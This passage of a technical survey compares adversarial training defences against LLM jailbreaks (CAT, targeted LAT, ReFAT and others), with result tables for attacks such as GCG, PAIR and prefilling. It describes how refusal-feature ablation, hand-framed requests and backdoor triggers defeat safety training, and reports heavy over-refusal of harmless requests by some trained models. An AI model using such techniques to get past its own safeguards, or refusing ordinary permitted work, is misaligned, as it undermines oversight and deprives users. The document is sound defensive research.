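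$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. The O notation hides constant factors. A longer or stronger attack raises the bound. A larger training radius ε lowers it, even though training perturbs embeddings and the test attack changes inputs. Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why CAT works.

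The bound is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Consider the simplest case, where each point is a single number with variance 1, the prompt is long, and the embedding just multiplies by σ. Their solution then gives the correct answer multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and an attack can move the model's answer by 1. If ε equals σ, the attack can move it by only 0.5, but the model answers 5 when there is no attack. A larger ε pushes every answer towards zero.

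The bound doesn't reflect this drawback. In the proof, Fu and Wang replace the term that lowers the error for correct predictions with zero, which is valid for an upper bound. The constant at the end of the bound is the average squared size of the correct answers, and no choice of ε reduces it. A model that always answered zero would have an error half as large as this constant. The theorem therefore never guarantees that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt, the regression equivalent of a model that refuses everything.

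The proof also assumes normally distributed points, a particular starting state for the parameters, and training on a simplified loss that overestimates the real one, all of which are common in this kind of theory. The bigger difference from a chat model is the attack. The theorem's attacker moves existing examples by a limited amount and doesn't change their number, their labels or the final question, which is closer to GCG than to PAIR. Someone who rewords a harmful request changes the question itself, often changes its length, and can move the embeddings any distance.

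Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, deal with rewording more directly, though for text classifiers. They use a reference model to measure how much a paraphrase changes the meaning of a text, and ask how far it can move the representation inside the classifier under attack. For small changes, the answer is

$$\text{(largest shift in the classifier)}^2 \approx \eta^2\,\lambda^*$$

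where η is the permitted change in meaning and λ* depends on the text and the two models. If λ* is large, a paraphrase that means nearly the same thing can still move the representation a long way. Closeness in meaning therefore gives no assurance that a reworded prompt stays inside the ball that training covered.

Their theory is also continuous, while real attackers try a finite list of paraphrases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the two agree if the list covers the neighbourhood densely enough. Without that condition, a successful paraphrase still proves that the classifier is vulnerable, but a failed search may have missed a wording that works.

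### Testing the regulariser

The bound of Fu and Wang grows when some singular values are very large or the smallest is close to zero. They therefore added a regulariser to CAT, an extra loss that penalises the spread of the singular values around their mean σ̄:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

They trained six models with CAT and with this version, ER-CAT, and ran six attacks on 100 harmful requests, repeating each jailbreak prompt five times. Four attacks add a suffix: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and an AutoDAN unrelated to the genetic algorithm of the same name. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, which is a hand-written role-play prompt. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length. Each cell gives results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT,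 in that order.

| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Ordinary answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
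| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Plain CAT reduced the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, including all six with PAIR. That is a much better result against rewording than Xhonneux and colleagues had found. PAIR's success rate against Mistral fell to 12.2%, but the share of Mistral's ordinary answers that the judge preferred also fell, from 91% to 16%. A model that answers ordinary questions this badly may be just as bad at helping an attacker.

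The regulariser's results are mixed. Attacks succeeded less often against ER-CAT than against CAT in 18 combinations, more often in 13 and equally often in five. ER-CAT did better against every attack on Llama 2 and worse against every attack on Vicuna, though it preserved far more of Vicuna's usefulness.

These differences are also hard to attribute to the regulariser. Fu and Wang gave the safety losses a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying the regulariser's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. A run with the lower weight and no regulariser would have separated the effects of the two changes.

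They also did not test the theorem's main prediction, because they kept ε at 0.05 throughout. Xhonneux and colleagues had varied ε on Gemma and concluded that a larger value made the model more robust but less useful, although their appendix describes the opposite trend.

### Harder examples, and a failure to transfer

CAT averages its loss over all harmful requests, so the few on which the model still fails may have little influence on training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell et al., 2026) introduces WARDEN, which keeps the same perturbations but gives those requests more weight. A request with loss Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the requests with the highest loss.

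WARDEN improved protection against attacks outside the training data. On Mistral trained with CAPO, it cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 29% to 7.5% and that of GCG from 55% to 27.5%. On Zephyr trained with CAPO, it roughly halved the average attack success rate, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues did not test PAIR, and they warn that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

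Their baselines also show how much CAT can vary. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against a published CAT version of Llama 3 8B and on 22.5% against one they retrained from the public code. Many of the differences between methods in this area are smaller than this 20-point gap.

Embedding attacks have also failed to help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore such instructions, starting from a fixed set of written injections. They then inserted ten adjustable vectors into or after each injection and optimised them to make the model obey it. Training on the written injections alone left an attack success rate of 1.8%. With the vectors added, the rate was between 2.2% and 7.0% across six set-ups.

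A longer inner search helped, but it could also lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In the set-up that reached 2.2%, doubling the search from five steps to ten cut that score from 45.2% to 25.9%. These vectors were added to the prompt, whereas CAT makes small changes to existing embeddings, so the result doesn't contradict the gains against GCG. But here the written examples did better without the embedding attack, and Chen and colleagues used text attacks for the rest of their experiments.

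## Targeted latent training against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues introduced targeted LAT in 2024 and published a journal version in 2025. Their adversary perturbs the model's hidden activations to draw out a particular harmful answer, and training teaches the model to refuse under the same perturbation. The method combines the harmful target answer from CAT, which perturbs only the embeddings, with the hidden-layer perturbations from Casper and colleagues, whose adversary had no target.

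### One training step

Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. Sheshadri and colleagues got the requests by showing Mistral 7B examples from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and having it write more. They grouped the results by similarity and kept one from each group to make the set varied. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers. Llama 2, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals.

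In each training step, the model first reads a request. The adversary adds a vector to the residual stream at every token position of the request, and does this at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Projected gradient descent adjusts all these vectors together to minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x, \delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta_\ell\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ at each layer } \ell$$

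Here P(ŷ | x, δ) is the probability the perturbed model assigns to the harmful answer. The first term falls as that answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely.

The outer step keeps the perturbation it was handed, δ*, and updates the model's parameters with the two answers swapped:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y \mid x, \delta^*) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(\hat{y} \mid x, \delta^*)\big)$$

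These are R2D2's "toward" and "away" losses, which need no floor like the one in CAT.

The adversary perturbs only the activations for the request, because the answer differs between the two training steps. The inner step uses the harmful answer and the outer step uses the refusal, so a vector fitted to the tenth word of the harmful answer would have no counterpart in the refusal.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose by experiment to perturb four layers. They found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they generally spaced the layers evenly. The perturbation at each layer has its own bound, ε, but the residual stream carries earlier changes forward, so by layer 30 an activation may have moved much further than ε.

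A third loss protects the model's ordinary behaviour on harmless conversations, with no adversary present. For Llama 2, it was normal fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public set of conversations. For Llama 3, it was a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which compares the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original, P₀:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t P_0(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_0(t \mid x)}{P_\theta(t \mid x)}$$

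The sum runs over possible next tokens t, and it is zero when the two models assign them the same probabilities. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the answers in the dataset, which may be worse than its own. The KL penalty only trains the model to keep answering as it did before, and it generally gave better results.

### How the trained models did against six attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models with plain requests and five jailbreak styles: PAIR, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt (an earlier search over tokens) and many-shot prompts combined with GCG. None of the five styles appeared in the latent training. They judged success with StrongREJECT and averaged the results for trained models over three runs. All figures are success rates in per cent.

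| Attack | Llama 2 7B: original | Llama 2 7B: R2D2 | Llama 2 7B: embedding perturbations | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: refusal training | Llama 3 8B: embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 17.7 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
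| GCG | 16.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

On Llama 3, perturbations cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% after refusal training to 3.3%, and prefilling's from 13.5% to 6.8%. The PAIR result is more reliable because the drop is about eight times its standard error, while the drop for prefilling is only about two and a half times its standard error, which isn't much with three runs. Prefilling was also the most successful attack on the finished model, perhaps partly because it acts on the opening of the answer, where the adversary never placed a perturbation.

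Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama 3 model with both kinds of perturbation, CAT's on the embeddings and LAT's on the hidden layers. They did not train a Llama 3 model with only one kind, so the gain might come mostly from the embedding perturbations.

On Llama 2, the experiments included a model trained with embedding perturbations alone. Adding latent perturbations produced the best average robustness of any version, and the combined model matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. But the embedding perturbations had already cut every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, so the latent perturbations can't have lowered any rate by more than a few points.

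Refusal training seems to have made Llama 3 more vulnerable to PAIR, raising the attack's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%. However, the figure for the original model depends heavily on the judge, and was 54.0% with HarmBench's. The choice of judge also affects the comparison with R2D2. With StrongREJECT, PAIR succeeded about twice as often against the Llama 2 model trained with R2D2 as against the one trained with embedding perturbations. With HarmBench's judge, the rates were nearly equal, at 18.0% for R2D2 and 17.7% for embedding perturbations.

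The side effects were small in these tests. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Llama 2 answered 96.2% of them, down from 97.6% before training.

The training also took little compute. Measured in passes through the model, the combined method used 9 times as much compute as refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much. Embedding perturbations alone also used 9 times as much, so adding the latent ones took no extra passes. The combined method needed about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but Sheshadri and colleagues measured a smaller saving of about 36 times fewer GPU hours, because a GPU can run many passes at once.

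### Does the adversary need a target?

To test whether targeting a harmful answer mattered, Sheshadri and colleagues trained another Llama 3 with an untargeted adversary, which only tried to stop the model from refusing. This model was as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, against most attacks, but much less robust against GCG and prefilling. It kept slightly more of its general ability.

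Both of those attacks work by making the answer begin by agreeing to the request. An untargeted adversary is not optimized to produce such an opening, which may explain the difference, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not examine what the perturbed models wrote.

They also tried to jailbreak Llama 3 by hand after its targeted latent training. This was relatively difficult, but they succeeded, for example by presenting a request as a question that had come up in a school history lesson. The attack needed no optimisation or knowledge of the model's internals. So although the five automated attacks had a low success rate, a person with a little patience could still jailbreak the model.

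In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) report an outside test of LAT on a wider range of jailbreak styles. They applied the published LAT recipe to four newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their attacks included role play, several kinds of persuasion and requests split into pieces. They compared LAT with their own defence, which adjusts activations while the model is running. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B the two defences were about equally safe, but LAT reduced usefulness more. Their defence also lets developers adjust the balance between safety and usefulness after training, which LAT does not.

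### What still has to be written down

Targeted LAT doesn't need written attack styles, but it still needs a large set of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and one harmful answer. Later work argues that using a single fixed answer makes the perturbations too narrow.

The language of the training requests also seems to matter. *MULBERE* (2025) extends targeted LAT to harmful requests in several languages. Llama 2 resisted multilingual jailbreaks far better after this training than after targeted LAT in English alone. Translation is a standard jailbreak style, and here perturbing the activations of English requests was a poor substitute for training on requests in other languages.

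In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors, also called trojans, that other researchers had planted in five models. Each model behaved well until a secret keyword appeared in the prompt, and then it helped with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. They ran DPO with and without LAT, and in some runs they also added a red team's best guesses at the keyword to the prompts.

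This is almost a direct comparison of written guesses and perturbed activations. A reward model scored each model's answers when the real keyword was present, with higher scores for safer answers. One model started at −12.9. DPO raised its score to −8.7, and DPO with the written guesses raised it to −4.2. DPO with LAT and no guesses raised it to 2.7, and adding the guesses helped a little more, bringing it to 3.8. LAT greatly weakened the backdoor in all five models and usually lowered their MMLU scores by about one point.

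These results are much clearer than the ones Casper and colleagues got when they tried to remove trojans with an untargeted adversary. Here the adversary could aim at harmful answers from a public dataset, so the training required only a rough idea of the bad behaviour and no knowledge of the trigger.

### Training on personality statements

Harmful requests might also be unnecessary if the adversary needs only a rough idea of bad behaviour. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) replaces these requests with 66 statements from psychology, mostly from a public pool of questionnaire items. Some express good traits, such as "I try to follow the rules", and others express bad ones. The model responds to each statement as if filling in a questionnaire about itself. The adversary perturbs the model's activations to draw out the wrong response, and training teaches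 the model to keep agreeing with the good statements and disagreeing with the bad ones.

A few months later, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) revised the method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They used 66 statements of bad traits, such as "I take advantage of others" and "I leave my belongings around", and trained the model to answer each one with "I do not agree with this statement". The adversary perturbed the embeddings and the same four layers as in targeted LAT. They used no harmless data or KL penalty, and training took minutes on one GPU.

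The table gives success rates in per cent. The Llama figures come from the first study and the Mistral figures from the second.

| Model | Training | Plain request | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 17 | 27 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| | Targeted LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| | Personality statements | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 3 | 40 | 7 | 17 | 15 | 21 |
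| | Targeted LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Personality statements | 3 | 34 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 79 | 78 | 81 | 74 | 73 | 68 |
| | Personality statements | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 17 |

On Llama 3, the statements worked almost as well as thousands of harmful requests. Merzouk and colleagues also cut all six rates to zero or nearly zero on Qwen3 8B, a newer model. On Llama 2, the statements barely helped. When Le and colleagues tuned the training for maximum robustness, GCG's success rate against Llama 2 fell to 16%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 78% to 60%.

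LAT's near-perfect results for Llama 2 are misleading because the model answered only 13% of harmless requests, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24% to 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues reported almost no loss of compliance on their own harmless requests, so the two groups evidently did not test equivalent models. The *MIXAT* study also reports failed attempts to reproduce the released model.

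After training, plain requests worked on Mistral 33% of the time and GCG worked 3% of the time, so adding a GCG suffix made a request much less likely to succeed. The fluent attacks, PAIR and TAP, also retained more of their effectiveness than the optimised strings did. Training lasted only eight steps on Mistral, compared with 30 on Qwen3, and Merzouk and colleagues expect more training or tuning to help.

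The claim that harmful requests are unnecessary applies only to the last stage of training. The developers of Llama and Qwen had already trained them to refuse such requests, and the personality statements may simply strengthen that habit. Mistral had received much less safety training, so its large drop shows that strong prior safety training isn't essential, but the 33% on plain requests suggests that it helps.

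#### A safer character, or more refusals?

Disagreeing with 66 statements in a row might teach a model to refuse everything. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of a thousand harmless requests that look toxic. The original Qwen3 refused 53% of them, the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, and the model trained with targeted LAT refused 99%. A model can therefore become much harder to jailbreak with a moderate rise in over-refusal. The earlier version of the method over-refused far more, at 97.3% against 99.6% for LAT. Le and colleagues call this better calibration, but the difference has little practical value because both models refuse nearly everything.

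The 99% for LAT also shows that measured side effects depend heavily on the requests used. Sheshadri and colleagues' harmless requests resembled the harmful ones only in style, and their Llama 3 model answered nearly all of them. The OR-Bench requests are harder because they touch on the same subjects as harmful ones, such as drugs, weapons and hacking.

The two studies seem to differ on how much the content of the statements matters. Le and colleagues reversed the answers on Llama 3, so that the model agreed with bad traits and disagreed with good ones. TAP then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% against the original model. They concluded that the traits themselves provided the protection. Merzouk and colleagues tried reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers and traits unrelated to safety on Qwen3. All of these could eventually cut the success rate of plain requests to 5%, but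 the models lost much more of their general knowledge in the process.

Low attack success is therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired a better character, since training on nonsense can also lower attack success by damaging the model. It is better evidence that training on sensible statements lowered attack success with less damage. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that rejecting a bad trait changes the model's activations in one narrow direction, while endorsing a good trait constrains them in many. They did not test this, but propose comparing the narrow direction with the one a model uses to refuse harmful requests.

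The model might have learned refusal directly from one sentence in the questionnaire's instructions, which said it could decline to answer and gave the exact words to use. When Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained the model, plain requests still succeeded only 4% of the time.

The comparison with LAT is less even than it looks. Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT's training as soon as the model's usefulness began to decline, which left the model more vulnerable than in the original study. They also say LAT's training requests came from HarmBench, the source of the test requests, which would give LAT an advantage. But Sheshadri and colleagues say they generated the training requests from AdvBench examples. If so, neither method had trained on the exact test requests, although LAT had trained on similar ones.

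### Which layers and positions to perturb

Merzouk and colleagues also confined the adversary to one layer at a time. Perturbing layers 8 to 16 lowered attack success most, while perturbing only the embeddings or the last layers did much less. Perturbing all five places at once reached the same robustness in fewer steps than perturbing any single layer. The size of the perturbation, ε, mattered less. Raising it above 1 brought little further gain, and they used 6. Other set-ups may be more sensitive, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the layers and ε all strongly influenced their results.

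He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied positions as well as layers. They worked with classifiers built from language models, so a successful attack here means a wrong label rather than a harmful answer. Their method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains a small correction to its activations at one layer:

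$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

R selects a few directions in the activation h. The correction replaces the values along those directions with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training adjusts only R, W and b, which make up at most 0.02% of the model's parameters in the main experiments.

He and colleagues applied the perturbation and the correction to the last few tokens of the input, since their attacks add ten tokens at the end. When they covered only the final token, GCG fooled a film-review classifier 61% of the time. Covering the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on normal reviews. The experiment changed both where the model was attacked in training and where it was defended, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

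They also proved a result that explains why one token is too few. A transformer's attention step computes its output at the last position, T, as a weighted sum of information from all earlier positions. If the correction repairs only the last position, the attacked positions before it still feed into that sum. With o as the output on clean text and ô as the output under attack,

$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_{t<T} \alpha_{T,t}\, W_V \Delta_t\Big\| - E$$

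Δₜ is the disturbance left at position t, α is the last position's attention weight on t, and W_V converts the activation into the information that attention passes on. E covers changes in the attention weights and any error in repairing the last position. If E is large, the bound is vacuous, so the theorem describes how an attack can leak through but does not guarantee that it will.

In He and colleagues' experiments, the correction worked poorly in late layers and better in early and middle ones. By the last layers, the disturbance has passed through most of the network, and a small correction may be unable to undo it. This agrees with the results on Qwen3 and with Casper and colleagues' finding that early layers worked best in language models. The experiments don't establish which layers are best for a chat model, because they mainly varied where the correction was applied, and the classifiers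 never had to refuse anything.

Their comparison of defences is more directly useful here, because R2D2 trains on written GCG attacks and LAT does not. These are GCG's success rates in per cent:

| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5 3B | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 26 |
| Film reviews, Pythia 1.4B | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
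| Spam, Pythia 1.4B | 96 | 11 | – | 29 | 8 |
| Password matching, Pythia 1.4B | 92 | 4 | – | 88 | 52 |

LAT beat R2D2 on film reviews, even though R2D2 had been trained against the attack used in the test. R2D2 had only a few rounds of training, and He and colleagues say that more might have improved it. LAT-ReFT was usually less robust than full LAT but used about 30% less compute per step. Part of that saving came from running the inner search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons, the units between the attention steps, removed. When half were removed, GCG's success rate rose to 89% on film reviews with Pythia.

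LAT hardly helped on password matching. The task's inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix can make up nearly half of what the model reads. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt. Such a suffix may well push the activations outside the ball that training covered. If so, the written attacks gave R2D2 examples that LAT's adversary never reached.

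## Training with the refusal feature removed

Targeted LAT searches for a new damaging perturbation at every training step. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) calculated the perturbation instead. They argue that very different jailbreaks all push a model's activations in the same direction, and that averaging activations on ordinary prompts is enough to find it. Their method, ReFAT, removes this direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

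If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal feature, developers don't need a list of attack styles. A model that still refuses with this feature removed should resist any jailbreak that suppresses it, including styles nobody has invented yet.

### Computing the refusal feature

Arditi and colleagues discovered the direction in 2024. When they removed it from chat models' activations, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Yu and colleagues computed it from 500 harmful requests in AdvBench and 500 everyday instructions in Alpaca, another public dataset. At each layer l, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

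$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here h(x) is the residual stream at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts its answer. The vector r is the refusal feature. Refusal-feature ablation is an edit that makes a harmful request look harmless along this one direction:

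$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The unit vector r̂ points along r, so r̂r̂ᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies along the refusal feature. The edit replaces that part with its average over harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues had removed it without replacing it. Yu and colleagues found that doing so noticeably damaged Llama 3 8B, perhaps because that model's activations on harmless prompts are not centred near zero along r.

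### Four attacks and one direction

To test the shared mechanism, Yu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of hand-written jailbreak templates. For each successful attack, they subtracted the activation on the plain request from the activation on the attacked version. They then averaged these differences and compared the result with −r using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

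In all but the earliest layers, the shifts from all four attacks lined up much better with −r than with a baseline direction computed from random groups of prompts. But two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a shift can clearly beat this baseline and still point mostly in directions other than −r.

A second experiment by Yu and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They reran the successful jailbreaks, but reset each activation's component along r to its average on the original harmful requests. Almost all the attacks then failed. The reset would have had little effect on attacks that worked without changing the refusal feature, so these attacks probably needed to lower it.

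The attacks may have needed other changes besides suppressing the refusal feature. Adding the feature can make a model refuse even a harmless prompt, so the reset might stop an attack that works in several ways at once. Yu and colleagues report that the reset barely changed the models' general ability. But their table labels the edit as ablation, which lowers the feature instead of restoring it, so it is unclear which edit they checked.

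They also argue that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could choose. They ranked the refusal feature against 99 random vectors of the same length by how far each pushed the model from refusal towards compliance. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked among the most damaging. This is weak evidence about the worst case, because an adversary that searches for a perturbation, as in LAT, should easily beat 99 random vectors.

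The "safety" score printed for this ranking is also backwards, because it falls when a refusal becomes more likely. It divides the log-probability of a refusal by that of a harmful answer. Both are negative, so a more likely refusal brings the numerator, and therefore the score, closer to zero. The intended score is presumably the ratio of the two probabilities themselves, which should be high for a safe model.

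### How the training works

To see what ReFAT does to an activation, suppose a layer's activations have only two numbers. Harmful requests average (5, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), so the refusal feature is their difference, (4, 0). One harmful request produces (6, 2).

During training, ReFAT subtracts the whole feature, which gives (2, 2). Ablation at test time instead sets the first number to 0 and then adds the harmless average of 1, which gives (1, 2). Yu and colleagues left the harmless average out of training because including it required an extra computation and made little difference.

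After subtraction, this request's first number is still a little above the harmless average, because it started above the harmful average. Test-time ablation removes this remaining sign of harm. Both methods leave the second number at 2, which is of little use to the original model because harmful and harmless requests have the same average there. To refuse reliably, the model has to learn another way to represent harm, either in the second number or in later layers.

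The training loop has four steps:

1. Every four training steps, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recompute the refusal feature at each layer, because the activations change as the model learns.
2. With probability 0.5, subtract the feature from the activations of the current harmful requests. Yu and colleagues did this in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests.
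4. Train it to answer harmless requests normally, with no subtraction.

With H for the activations at every layer and R for the refusal features, the loss for one harmful pair (x, y) and one harmless pair (x_u, y_u) is

$$L = -\,p\,\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H-R) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u, H), \qquad p = 0.5$$

Unlike the losses in CAT and targeted LAT, this loss contains no harmful answer, so the developer only has to supply harmful requests and refusals. The training data had 5,000 requests of each kind, plus 150 harmless examples from XSTest to limit over-refusal. The finished model runs without the subtraction.

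### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. The success rates in the table are percentages, averaged over three judges.

| Model | Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Hand-written templates | Direct ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| | Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
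| | R2D2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 |
| | CAT | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| | Targeted LAT | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| | ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| | Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| | R2D2 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| | CAT | 9.7 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
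| | ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| | Refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| | CAT | 4.4 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 |
| | ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

ReFAT's training data contained none of the four written attacks. ReFAT did best against PAIR, where it had the lowest attack success rate on all three models. PAIR relies on fluent rewording, which was CAT's weak point in its first tests, so the result is evidence that training with a single direction removed can protect against such rewording. The low success rates for direct ablation are less surprising, since ReFAT trains the model against nearly the same edit.

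Targeted LAT did better than ReFAT on GCG and worse on PAIR, but the comparison is uneven. Yu and colleagues used a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already released, which was trained on different data from the other defences, all of which used the same set. Yu and colleagues also tried several settings for ReFAT but kept the defaults for CAT and R2D2, which they say those methods' developers had already tuned well.

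The results in the table also don't fully fit the shared mechanism. If jailbreaks were just indirect ways of removing the refusal feature, none of them should do better than removing it directly. But on the Mistral model trained with ReFAT, AutoDAN succeeded 28.5% of the time and direct ablation 21.1%. On Llama, GCG also succeeded slightly more often than ablation. On the LAT model, ablation succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% for GCG and 0.1% for AutoDAN, so a model can evidently become hard to jailbreak with text while its refusal feature stays easy to remove.

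ReFAT takes little compute. Yu and colleagues report that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total passes through the model, but that ratio counts only forward passes. Per training step, R2D2 needs 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes, and ReFAT needs 1.5 forward and 1 backward. Counting both kinds, R2D2 needs about 1,000 times as many passes as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT need about nine times as many.

### Answers in Italian

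Some GCG prompts still worked on the Llama model after ReFAT. Yu and colleagues noticed that many of these led the model to write in an unusual way. In one example it answered in Italian, and in another it used very colloquial English.

The refusal feature is a difference between averages, and Yu and colleagues computed it from plain English instructions. The model may represent harm somewhat differently when it writes in Italian. If so, training without the English feature gives the model little practice at refusing in Italian. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the feature from a more varied set of requests. Developers would then have to choose which languages and ways of writing to include, which is partly the same task as listing attack styles. However, Yu and colleagues report only two examples and don't say how many of the failures followed this pattern.

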